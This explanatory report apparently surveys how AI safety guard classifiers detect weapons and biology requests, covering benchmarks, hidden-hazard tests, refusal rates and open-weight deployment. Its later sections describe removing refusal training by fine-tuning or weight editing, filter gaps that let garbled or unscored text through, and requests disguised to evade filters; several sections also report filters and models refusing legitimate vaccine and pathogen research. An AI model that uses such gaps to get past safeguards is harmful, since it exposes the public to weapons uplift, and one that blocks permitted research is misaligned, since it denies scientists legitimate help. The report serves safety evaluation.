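These results provide very little information about weapons. Harsh and colleagues kept only prompts that fit one of eight categories: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. They classified the "terrorism and weapons" category in BeaverTails, one of the four datasets, as a security matter and removed it. They also removed non-violent crimes and illegal goods from another dataset. A few weapons requests may remain among the violent prompts, but the test has no weapons category or weapons score.

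The overall figures mostly reflect offensive language. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the prompts, including all the safe ones. Harsh and colleagues scored its texts with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, and labelled a text unsafe if its highest score exceeded 0.5. Many of the "missed" items are therefore texts that another classifier rated toxic, and they need not ask for anything dangerous. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves a similar toxicity test out of its evaluation for this reason. HaloGuard is designed to let through an insult typed into a chatbot, because it contains no request for dangerous help.

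Llama Guard 4's low recall has a similar explanation. The model has no category for profanity in its taxonomy, and it caught 12% of the profane prompts, compared with 81% of the violent ones. This explanation fits gpt-oss-safeguard less well, since that model received a policy for each category and still caught only 37% of the violent prompts.

Qwen3Guard ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted its third verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall from 83.97% to 46.75%, raised precision from 69% to 89%, and put the guard in tenth place. Even with "controversial" counted as unsafe, Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the 154 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a model should refuse, while Llama Guard 4 caught 93%. An operator mainly concerned with dangerous requests could reasonably rank Llama Guard 4 above Qwen3Guard.

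Harsh and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for labelling the toxic texts, using the same prompts and the same answers from the guard. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the share of all prompts counted as unsafe from about 91% to about 24%, and lowered Qwen3Guard's F1 score from 82% to 49%.

### Other averages and their labels

The ranking looks quite different on seven other sets of English prompts. Lenin and colleagues compiled average F1 scores for these sets, and the 4-billion-parameter HaloGuard 1.0 has the highest (92.1%), followed by its 0.8-billion version (90.9%), Shieldstral (88.9%), gpt-oss-safeguard (88.1%), the largest Qwen3Guard (86.2%), WildGuard (85.8%) and Llama Guard 4 (75.9%). The guard that came second to last in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues is ahead here of the one that came first, although the Qwen3Guard version is larger.

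Some of the seven sets are now too easy to show differences between the guards. Most guards score between 98% and 100% on the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. Llama Guard 4 averages 76%, but it scores 98% on SimpleSafetyTests and only 51% on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

Labeling errors in the benchmarks also affect guards' scores. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with a benchmark. By their constitution, the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of these, the guard was wrong in 45.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. They judged 77% of the harmful prompts the guard had supposedly missed to be harmless, including a request for a plan for world domination. Only 3% of the guard's false positives were benchmark errors. Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1 score from 90.9% to 95.3%. Because the developers were judging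 their own guard by their own constitution, an outside reviewer might have found fewer benchmark errors. But even a fraction of this increase would exceed the gap between many of the leading guards.

Artificial Analysis ran its comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, but describes its analysis as independent. It tested the guards on 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, a set designed to expose guards that react to alarming words in safe questions. The headline score is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so the 450 XSTest prompts count as much as all of ToxicChat.

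The comparison tested the guards only on prompts and reports results by dataset, with no separate score for weapons. But it lists recall alongside specificity, the share of safe prompts that a guard allows, so readers can see which kind of error each guard makes. It advises operators in high-stakes fields to check recall for the harms in their own field before the overall F1 score.

*CircleGuardBench*, a benchmark from the company White Circle, is more relevant to weapons misuse. One of its 17 categories covers weapons, explosives and hazardous materials, explicitly including chemical and biological agents. The benchmark also contains harmful requests reworded to get past filters. But its published summary gives no result for the weapons category. Its main score is the product of several F1 scores, reduced for errors and slowness, so a perfectly accurate guard that is too slow can score at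 most 0.7. White Circle sells guard models and reports that its own two did best.

### One test with a weapons score

Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral*, breaks results down by weapons category. The 52 narrowest categories in its test of unfamiliar rules include "WMDs" and "Conventional Weapons". The table compares guards' F1 scores for "WMDs" with their averages on ordinary text benchmarks, which come from The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*.

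| Guard | Average F1, text benchmarks | F1, "WMDs" |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 84.9% | 96.6% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 84.9% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 84.0% | 64.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 83.3% | 89.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 95.4% |

The guards rank very differently on average score and on "WMDs" score. ShieldGemma has by far the lowest average but the second-highest "WMDs" score, while Qwen3Guard's average is within a point of the best and its "WMDs" score is the lowest of the six. All four guards designed to accept the operator's rule score above 89% on "WMDs". The guards with fixed rules score below 68%, including WildGuard at 45.1% and the older Nemotron Safety Guard at 65.5%.

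The test contrasts each category with a closely related one, much as Shieldstral's synthetic training samples do. For "WMDs", the related category is conventional weapons, so a guard has to answer "yes" to a harmful text about weapons of mass destruction and "no" to a harmful text about guns, for example. The results therefore don't show that Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard 4 misses a third of weapons requests.

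If texts about the two kinds of weapon were equally common, a guard that flagged every text would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 score of 66.7%. Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and the older Nemotron guard all have F1 scores within two points of that. They may be flagging both kinds of weapon, which most operators would want.

The high scores show that a guard can apply a rule about weapons of mass destruction and separate them from other weapons. This is useful to an operator who wants a stricter threshold for weapons of mass destruction. But the comparison texts for this category are about another harmful subject. They include nothing from the historian, the vaccine researcher or the hospital planner, so the test does not measure how often a guard would block them. The test also measures topic rather than uplift, so a guard could score 96.6% and still let through the unnamed laboratory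 procedure.

### What an average F1 score can say about weapons

An average F1 score is a fair first check on a general-purpose filter. A guard that does badly on many kinds of request, under rules similar to the operator's own, will probably work poorly in an ordinary chat service. The average can also help an operator choose between guards of similar size and speed, as long as their scores differ by more than the likely error in the labels.

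A classifier's average recall doesn't show its recall for weapons requests. Llama Guard 4's 69% recall, for example, is an average over 13 categories, including S9, the weapons category. If recall for S9 were zero, the other twelve would need to average about 75%. If it were 100%, they would need about 66%. Both are plausible, so an operator can learn almost nothing about S9 from the published average.

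Weapons requests affect a guard's score even less when a test pools all its prompts. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts, ten of which are weapons requests. A guard that flags 900 of the harmful prompts, including all ten weapons requests, and also flags 100 legitimate prompts has an F1 score of 90%. If it missed all ten weapons requests and did everything else the same, its score would be 89.4%. That drop is smaller than the gap between Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard on the seven prompt benchmarks.

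A guard with a high average can still do poorly on one test. HaloGuard 2.0 has the highest average among the guards that Lenin and colleagues compared on answers, narrowly ahead of two versions of Qwen3Guard. But it missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, one of the six tests in that average.

Publishing a separate score for weapons would help only if the test contained enough weapons requests. A guard that catches 18 out of 20 has a measured recall of 90%, but with so few items its true recall could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The test would also need legitimate questions from the same fields, such as vaccine research and chemical safety, and a separate false positive rate for them. Otherwise a guard could get a perfect score by flagging every mention of a dangerous disease.

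## How guard models perform on weapons requests

In August 2026, LatchBio, a company that tests AI models on biology, ran six guards on dangerous and legitimate biology tasks and concluded that none was effective. Several of the same guards catch nearly every plainly worded weapons request in other tests. Both results can be right, because those requests are very different from LatchBio's tasks.

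### Tasks that hide the hazard

The tasks came from a benchmark described in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Fourteen specialists wrote its 107 tasks. The 46 "red-team" tasks are fictional requests that resemble ordinary research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein and attaches its sequence, and only an analysis of the sequence reveals that the protein is toxic. The 61 "routine" tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One asks for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, a task similar to antivenom research.

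Wintermute and colleagues stress that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe". A cautious developer might refuse some of them, and so be stricter than the journals that published the research. A false positive in this test is therefore a flag on legitimate work, some of which could also have harmful uses.

One set of experiments tested closed models working as agents, which can open files and run analysis tools. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had begun to reason. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team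 tasks (correlation 0.91), so the filters were probably reacting to technical vocabulary that both sets share.

LatchBio tested published guards, which anyone can run separately, because an outsider can't tell which part of a closed service blocked a request. It used 33 red-team tasks and 40 routine ones. The red-team tasks involved genetic constructs with both harmful and harmless uses, disguised pathogen genomes, and attempts to get around the safety screening of DNA orders. Because the guards cannot open files, LatchBio pasted the data into the prompt. It ran each guard three times on each task and used the majority verdict.

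Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard also received a 55-word biosecurity policy. It required them to flag anything that gives meaningful uplift towards biological weapons or dangerous pathogens and toxins, including attempts to conceal what a biological construct is. It allowed general, educational or defensive work without such uplift. The other four guards used their own rules.

### Results for the six guards

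The table shows the number of tasks each guard flagged. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, which show how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one, given so few tasks. The intervals and balanced accuracies are calculated from LatchBio's figures.

| Guard | Red-team tasks flagged (recall) | Routine tasks flagged (false positive rate) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
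| Llama Guard 4 | 25 of 33: 76% (59–87%) | 22 of 40: 55% (40–69%) | 60% |
| WildGuard | About 11 of 33: 33% (20–50%) | 11 of 40: 27.5% (16–43%) | 53% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 of 33: 24% (13–41%) | 11 of 40: 27.5% (16–43%) | 48% |
| Nemotron | 3 of 33: 9% (3–24%) | 5 of 40: 12.5% (5–26%) | 48% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold reported | 8 of 33: 24% (13–41%) | More than 20 of 40 | Below 36% |
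| Qwen3Guard | Not stated | 14 of 40: 35% (22–50%) | Unknown |

We can infer WildGuard's recall from its overall score. LatchBio reports that this score tied with Shieldstral's best, which was 40 correct verdicts out of 73. WildGuard allowed 29 routine tasks, so it must have caught about 11 threats.

Llama Guard 4 had the highest recall by a wide margin, but it flagged 47 of the 73 tasks, including more than half of the legitimate ones. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 71%. Guessing gives 50%, so the test is only weak evidence that the best guard did better than chance. gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron each flagged a slightly larger share of routine tasks than of threats.

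By plain accuracy, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 51%, below the 55% that a guard would get by never flagging anything.

Shieldstral returns a score, so LatchBio could look for a better threshold, but none gave more correct verdicts than one that flagged nothing. The average score was 0.005 for threats and 0.072 for routine tasks, and the highest score went to a routine toolkit for engineering *Salmonella* bacteria. The AUC was 0.41, below the 0.5 of random guessing, but with 33 threats and 40 routine tasks, its 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.54. The scores may therefore have been unrelated to the hazard rather than inversely related to it, and they would not help an operator in either case. Shieldstral did do well in Mistral's own weapons test, where the task was to recognise the subject of the text.

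### Flags for the wrong reasons

Llama Guard 4's category codes suggest that it seldom identified a biological weapon as such, even when it flagged one. It applied its weapons category, S9, 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to threats. It flagged only 22 legitimate tasks, so these must be counts of individual runs. S9 therefore appeared in about 28% of the 120 legitimate runs and 3% of the 99 threat runs. The legitimate tasks given this code included an Ebola vaccine, an mpox vaccine, an analysis of drug resistance in influenza, and a gene drive against malaria (a genetic change designed to spread through wild mosquitoes).

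Llama Guard 4 flagged most of the threats it caught under S14, "Code Interpreter Abuse". LatchBio suspects that a script or sequence file in the prompt led the guard to classify the request as an attempt to misuse code. Operators can delete categories from Llama Guard's prompt, and a firm whose chat service runs no code might reasonably remove S14. It could then lose most of these detections without knowing it, though the exact effect is uncertain because the guard might use S9 more often if S14 were missing. A firm that blocked only S9 flags, hoping to stop only weapons requests, would have stopped vaccine researchers far more often than the people in the red-team tasks.

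Qwen3Guard classified the malaria gene drive as "Sexual Content" and a family tree of flu viruses as "Jailbreak", its label for attempts to trick a model. A person reviewing flags with such labels would probably dismiss them, even the correct ones.

Five of the six guards flagged the *Salmonella* toolkit, the gene drive, a study of a meningitis virus and a task on a mouse model of multiple sclerosis. Four flagged an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio attributes this to the guards' training text, where the names of these diseases appear alongside mentions of outbreaks and infections. That is plausible for Ebola but less so for multiple sclerosis, which is not infectious.

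gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, so its mistakes are easier to follow. The reasoning usually mentioned the right ideas: it cited the policy in 72% to 82% of runs and used the phrase "dual-use" in 68% to 81%. But it ended by calling the request legitimate in 84% of the runs on threats. In one of these, a request that appeared to concern crop improvement concealed a hazard in its data. The guard asserted that this was normal gene editing for agriculture and never examined the data that would have shown otherwise.

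The guard made the opposite error on the gene drive request. It classified the work as defensive but still flagged it, because the policy exempts defensive work only if it provides no uplift and the guard classed a specific engineering design as uplift. This is a defensible reading of the policy, so the error is partly due to the policy's wording. A clearer rule on public-health engineering might have prevented it.

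LatchBio also compared the length of the reasoning. On threats, the correct runs had a median of 343 words and the incorrect ones 141. On routine tasks, the incorrect runs were longer, at 321 words against 202. LatchBio speculates that longer reasoning helps the guard uncover hidden threats but also gives it more room to reach a wrong answer on harmless tasks. A simpler explanation is that gpt-oss-safeguard may write more when it is going to flag something. The longer runs were the correct ones on threats and the incorrect ones on routine tasks, and both ended in a flag. If this explanation is right, raising the reasoning effort would not necessarily catch more threats.

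When given long stretches of genetic sequence, WildGuard sometimes repeated a meaningless phrase or produced invented sequence instead of a verdict. If an operator's software blocks a request only when the answer is a clear "yes", these requests go through.

### How much weight the test can bear

The test has only 33 threats, so one more or one fewer detection changes recall by three percentage points, and the recall intervals for Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard are each 28 points wide. The large differences are still real, since Llama Guard 4's interval lies entirely above those of gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron. But the test is too small to rank WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron with any confidence.

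Some of the published figures also conflict. LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall score of roughly 28%, the lowest of the six. But catching 9% of 33 threats and passing 88% of 40 routine tasks would make 38 of 73 verdicts correct, or about 52%. The same calculation for Llama Guard 4 gives 59%, close to the stated 58%. LatchBio also gives Shieldstral a score of 0% at its worst threshold. If this is the share of correct verdicts, Shieldstral must have rated every routine task above every threat, and its AUC would have been 0. The overall scores may contain mistakes, or they may measure something different from the separate rates for threats and routine tasks. The separate rates are safer to use because they match the counts given elsewhere in the same analysis.

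The majority vote makes the results differ a little from normal use, because an operator usually runs a guard once per request. If a guard flags a threat in 30% of runs, a vote over three runs flags it only about 22% of the time. Voting raises the rate for threats that the guard flags in more than half of runs.

LatchBio concedes that some of the guards were not trained for these tasks. Several were trained on weapons of mass destruction in general but not on biological reasoning. LatchBio argues that developers regard biological weapons as a central danger, so their guards should handle such tasks anyway. This argument is convincing for an operator deciding whether a guard will stop a skilled person with a disguised request, since a failure has the same result whatever its cause. It is less convincing as a judgment of guards in general, because a guard might miss a toxin in a raw sequence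 and still catch someone who asks for a weapon in plain English.

The guards were also at a disadvantage because Wintermute and colleagues designed the tasks for agents with tools, and a guard that reads text once cannot compare a sequence with a database. The tasks were hard even for agents with tools. When the researchers asked agents to judge the tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the threats, compared with 13% when the agents just received the task. Few runs got past the providers' filters, so this gain is uncertain. Later systems have improved. LatchBio found that a recent version of Grok 4.6 had the best combined score so far for refusing disguised threats and completing routine research. That result is for a complete hosted service, but it suggests that the tasks are not impossible.

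LatchBio also did not test output filters. If the main model identifies a protein that the request concealed and names it in the answer, an output filter can judge a plain description, while the input filter had only a string of letters. If the main model follows the instructions without identifying the protein, the output filter has no more useful information than the input filter did. Nobody has measured how often each happens.

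Finally, the two policy-conditioned guards were tested with only one policy, which was far shorter than the length recommended for gpt-oss-safeguard and contained no worked examples. A longer policy might have improved the verdicts on vaccines and gene drives. It seems less likely to have helped with the hidden hazards, because the guard's mistake in those tasks was factual.

### False alarms in ordinary traffic

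Almost half of the tasks in the LatchBio test were threats, but in real traffic, nearly all biology requests come from students, researchers and curious people. The table applies the test's rates to a hypothetical service that receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are hazardous.

| Guard | Hazardous requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76 | 549,945 | About 1 in 7,200 |
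| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24 | 274,973 | About 1 in 11,500 |
| Nemotron | 9 | 124,988 | About 1 in 13,900 |

A request picked at random from this traffic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hazardous. A flag from Llama Guard 4 raises the chance to about 1 in 7,200, which is hardly enough to justify reviewing the request. With the other two guards, a flagged request is slightly less likely to be hazardous than one picked at random. An operator who blocked every request that Llama Guard 4 flagged would turn away more than half of the legitimate users and still let through 24 of the 100 hazardous requests.

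These figures are too pessimistic for most services, because the routine tasks resemble dangerous requests much more than ordinary biology questions do. If only 5% of legitimate requests resembled the routine tasks and Llama Guard 4 never flagged the rest, it would flag about 27,500 legitimate requests, and roughly one flag in 360 would be correct. A human team could perhaps review that many, but automatic blocking would still mostly affect scientists whose work involves pathogens.

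If a guard catches 76 of the 100 hazardous requests, it can wrongly flag at most 684 of the 999,900 legitimate ones for one flag in ten to be correct. That is a false positive rate of about 0.07%. A test with 40 legitimate tasks cannot confirm a rate that low, because a guard that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of several per cent.

### Plain requests for weapons

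Guards do much better when the user asks openly. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 safety systems, including most of the guards in LatchBio's test. Its dataset has 100 weapons requests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The researchers wrote 30, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. They excluded borderline cases, so the harmful purpose is obvious. A matching set pairs weapons requests with harmful answers to test output filters. The last column repeats recall from the LatchBio test for comparison, although the guard versions may differ.

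| Guard | Plain weapons requests (input filter) | Harmful weapons answers (output filter) | Hidden hazards (LatchBio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 100% (96–100%) | 100% (96–100%) | Not stated |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 98% (93–99%) | 97% (92–99%) | 9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97% (91–99%) | 98% (93–99%) | 24% |
| WildGuard | 97% (92–99%) | 92% (85–96%) | About 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 77% (68–84%) | 95% (89–98%) | 76% |
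| ShieldGemma 2B | 58% (48–67%) | 22% (15–31%) | Not tested |

Nemotron caught almost none of the hidden hazards but almost all of the plain requests, even though its category list does not mention chemical or biological weapons. It evidently learned from its training data that such requests are harmful and classifies them under another category. The figures for Qwen3Guard include "controversial" verdicts as flags.

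Llama Guard 4 had the highest recall on hidden hazards but nearly the lowest on plain requests, despite having a category written for them. This supports the suspicion that its success in the LatchBio test had little to do with recognizing weapons content. Its false positive rate was 55% on LatchBio's routine biology tasks but 2% on the 300 harmless requests that Waibl and colleagues used. As an output filter, it caught 95% of the harmful weapons answers, so operators who use it have a good reason to check answers as well as questions.

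*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), an earlier and smaller evaluation, found a similar result. Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of 30 direct weapons requests, with an interval of about 52% to 83%. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author and a research centre, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. The earlier study also tested LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, and each caught none of the 30 requests. These products look for attempts to trick a model, such as hidden instructions, and do not judge whether the subject is dangerous. An operator who used one of them as the only filter would have no protection against direct weapons requests.

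Weapons were one of the easier subjects for guard models. Across the 24 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested as input filters, detection averaged 90.5% for weapons and 66% for cheating, plagiarism and spam. A request that names a weapon and states a wish to make one gives a guard model a very clear signal.

A language model wrote about a third of the requests, and 20 of the 24 systems detected these slightly more easily than the other requests. The same model wrote all the harmful answers, which a second model then reworded. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether the technical content was correct, so the output scores measure whether a guard recognises text that looks like weapons instructions. The researchers also tested disguised requests, but only on general-purpose models and specialised detectors of such tricks, so there are no such figures for the guards in the table.

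The biggest gap is in the harmless items, which are all everyday requests, with none from vaccine researchers or chemical safety officers. Developers know this matters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on an earlier generation of its models, describes measuring false refusals with borderline prompts, which look risky but deserve an answer. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 everyday requests, but it flagged 35% of the routine biology tasks in the LatchBio test. Even for everyday requests, zero flags in 300 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, a guard that caught all 100 hazardous requests in the million above would also flag about 13,000 legitimate ones, and one flag in 131 would be correct.

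Many possible requests fall between the plain request and the hazard buried in a data file. For example, a person might describe a dangerous procedure in ordinary scientific language, without naming a weapon or attaching anything. Prompts for testing guards on such requests already exist, but so far they have been used for a different purpose.

### BioTIER and the main models

SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, developed BioTIER to measure which biology questions AI models refuse. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 52 models from ten developers, all of them main models rather than separate guards. The benchmark has therefore produced no recall or false positive rate for any guard, but it does show how often main models fail to refuse harmful questions that a guard would need to catch.

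Fifteen specialists wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts. Of those, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, which the developers think no ordinary user should get, and 149 concern research with serious potential for misuse, which they would make available to verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though many touch on risky subjects. The prompts range from blunt requests to indirect questions set in a research scenario, and some name no organism, so a model cannot rely on keywords. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A reply counted as a refusal if the provider's filter blocked it or if it lacked the substantive information the user asked for.

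Refusal rates on the 398 dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused the most (47.1%), followed by gpt-oss-20b (37.1%) and GLM 5.2 (33.4%). Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Marshall and colleagues measured whether models were willing to answer, but did not assess whether the answers were correct or would help anyone.

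gpt-oss-120b thus gave a substantive reply to about 53% of the dangerous prompts. How much a guard would reduce that depends on which of the earlier tests these prompts resemble. If gpt-oss-safeguard caught the remaining prompts as reliably as it catches plain weapons requests, the share answered would fall from 53% to less than 2%. If it did only as well as on hidden hazards, the share would fall to about 40%. The true figure probably lies somewhere in between, and running the guards on the existing BioTIER prompts would settle it at little cost.

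Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the dangerous prompts in its first evaluation and 73.5% in July 2026. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the rise to new blocking by Google's service rather than by the model itself. The share of harmless prompts answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. So a filter around a model can stop many more dangerous biology questions without blocking many harmless ones, at least when a large developer builds it for its own service. Google does not publish that filter, and it is unclear whether any downloadable guard would do as well.

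Hosted protection can also get weaker. Over roughly the same period, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%.

An operator may not need a separate guard to improve on these refusal rates. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b flagged 99.4% of plain weapons requests when the researchers asked it only to classify each prompt as harmful or not. Mariaccia and colleagues had earlier found that models often answer questions they would classify as harmful, in up to 30% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half for Mistral Large. Calling the main model a second time, with a one-line instruction to judge the request, might therefore catch dangerous questions it would otherwise answer. This would take more computing power than a small guard, and operators could just as easily leave it out.

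### Chemical, radiological and nuclear requests

Almost all the detailed evidence concerns biology. LatchBio and SecureBio tested only biology, though SecureBio plans to add chemical, radiological and nuclear questions to BioTIER. Waibl and colleagues used 100 weapons requests covering all four fields, but reported the results as a single figure. If a guard had 97% recall on that set, the three requests it missed could all have been about the same kind of weapon. Even if the set contained 25 requests for each field and a guard caught all 25 about nuclear weapons, its true recall on such requests could be as low as 87%.

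At least one study has compared main models across the four fields. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) sent ten models 200 prompts, 50 for each field, both directly and in disguised forms. The median rate of unsafe answers was 71% for chemical weapons, 66% for biological, 58% for radiological and 55% for nuclear. Rates varied far more between models than between fields. The study included no guards, and a main model's readiness to answer is weak evidence of whether a separate classifier would have flagged the question.

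No published test appears to report a guard's recall separately for chemical, radiological or nuclear requests, or its false positive rate among people who work in those fields. A guard may perform better or worse there than in biology. An operator who serves chemical engineers or nuclear medicine departments would have to test the guard on legitimate requests from those users before turning on automatic blocking.

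## How a deployment runs without the classifier

Recall and false positive rates describe how a safety classifier performs once someone has installed it. The usual instructions for running an open-weight model don't include a step for installing one, and the main model answers normally without it.

### From download to first answer

On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software development and other multi-step work. Amazon's Hugging Face page for Ergo gives three commands for running it with vLLM, a free program that loads a language model and answers requests over a network. The first installs vLLM. The second names the model, and vLLM downloads the weights if they are not already on the machine, loads them and opens a local address. The third sends a question to that address, and vLLM returns whatever the model writes.

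The same page has a version for programmers who call the model from their own code. The code loads the model, formats the user's message, generates an answer and converts the tokens back to text. It includes no input or output filter.

The hardware is a much bigger obstacle than the software. According to Cornelißen's article *Amazon Ergo* (2026) on the German site KIberblick, the smallest official version of Ergo is 626 GB, and the minimum hardware is four or eight current data-centre GPUs, depending on the type. At release, vLLM could run Ergo only in a preview version.

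Other large models need less hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. It also works with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Meta tested the model on programming and video-editing tasks entirely on such machines, so no outside company handled the prompts. The program Ollama can download and start a small model such as gpt-oss-20b with one command.

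Developers tell operators that they are responsible for adding filters. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, the model card for a small robotics model, makes users responsible for "implementing guardrails as well as other safety mechanisms, prior to deployment." The card's sample code loads the model, asks it a question about a video and converts the output tokens to text, but includes no guardrail. An operator who copies the code and skips the ethics section gets a working system without being reminded to add one.

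### What adding a guard takes

Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a tutorial for programmers, shows what the operator has to add. Mistral does not host Shieldstral as a service, so the operator has to run it. This requires:

- a second download, of about 7 GB;
- about 8 GB of GPU memory, on top of what the main model uses;
- code that puts each prompt or answer into the guard's format and waits for the result;
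- a written rule and a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the operator changes it;
- a decision about what to do with flagged items.

The tutorial's code for running the guard returns only a score and a true-or-false flag, which the examples print on the screen. The operator has to write the code that blocks an answer. The sample rules cover violence, hate speech, financial advice and several other subjects, but none mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

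A busy service would run the guard on a second vLLM server. Both servers use the same network port by default, so an operator who runs them on one machine has to change the port of one and divide the GPU memory between them.

The operator also needs a rule for checks that fail. If neither "yes" nor "no" is among the guard's twenty likeliest tokens, Mistral's code for the vLLM server produces a score of exactly 0.5. That doesn't exceed the default threshold, so the text passes. The tutorial's code for running the guard without a server would instead stop with an error. Such cases should be rare, because Mistral trained the guard to answer yes or no, but a weapons filter should probably block the text when the guard gives no verdict.

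Ready-made software removes some of this work. Mozilla.ai's documentation for Llama Guard describes a wrapper that fills in the template and reads the verdict. It supports Llama Guard 3 but not Llama Guard 4, which needs image-processing software that the wrapper does not install. The wrapper returns a verdict and the category codes but no score, which leaves the operator no threshold to adjust. It treats a text as valid unless the guard's reply contains the word "unsafe", so an empty or garbled reply also lets the text through.

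None of this is difficult for a software company, but it takes a day or more of work on a product that already appears to function, and ordinary users would not notice if the company skipped it.

### Leaving out a filter and removing refusals

An operator who leaves out the classifier does not change the main model. The model's files are identical to those in a filtered service, so nobody can tell from a copy of the weights whether its owner runs a classifier. Leaving it out takes no skill, and the operator may not know that it exists.

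*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safeguards by how much control over the deployment they require. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse, and the effects of both are in the weights that people download. Content filters work only if someone controls what goes into and comes out of the model. A malicious user who holds the weights can send prompts to the model directly, so neither filters nor rules about who may use the model can constrain that user.

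Unlike leaving out a classifier, removing refusal training means altering the model. Dombrowski and colleagues built their toolkit to measure how dangerous a model becomes after this removal. It uses two existing techniques, fine-tuning on examples of compliance and editing the weights directly without further training. Both require suitable hardware and some technical competence, though much less than building a model does. The researchers used eight H100 GPUs, enough for the toolkit as it stood to handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters. They had only 51 harmful examples for fine-tuning.

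The tests covered models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related biological knowledge hardly changed after the alteration. It rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Refusal training had therefore suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

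Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". A model with 85% accuracy would score 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.81 at 95%. The difference between the two scores is the "safety gap", which grew with model size. The estimate is only a rough proxy because the knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that answers them correctly may still give poor answers to dangerous ones. The models are also old now, and newer refusal training may be harder to remove.

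For their test, the researchers had a language model write dangerous questions, then used Llama Guard to discard any that it classed as safe. This left 1,111 questions: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. Llama Guard would therefore flag all of them if it ran as an input filter with the same settings. The altered models answered most of them because Llama Guard was not filtering their input.

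Removal can lower the quality of a model's answers. Fine-tuning usually lowered the ratings of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit had almost no effect on quality. Omitting a guard doesn't reduce quality, and it saves memory and time.

But leaving out the classifier achieves less than removing the model's refusals. A person who runs the original gpt-oss-120b without a classifier still faces the model's own refusals, which stopped 47% of the dangerous biology prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER test. Getting past those refusals requires an altered model.

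Users don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves. Once someone has published an altered copy, others can download it as easily as the original. According to Cornelißen, versions of Ergo with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face one day after its release. The skill required to remove refusals therefore protects a popular model only until the first altered copy appears.

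Refusals can also weaken by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer dangerous requests. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could do this without noticing. It would then need the classifier more, but may not have installed it.

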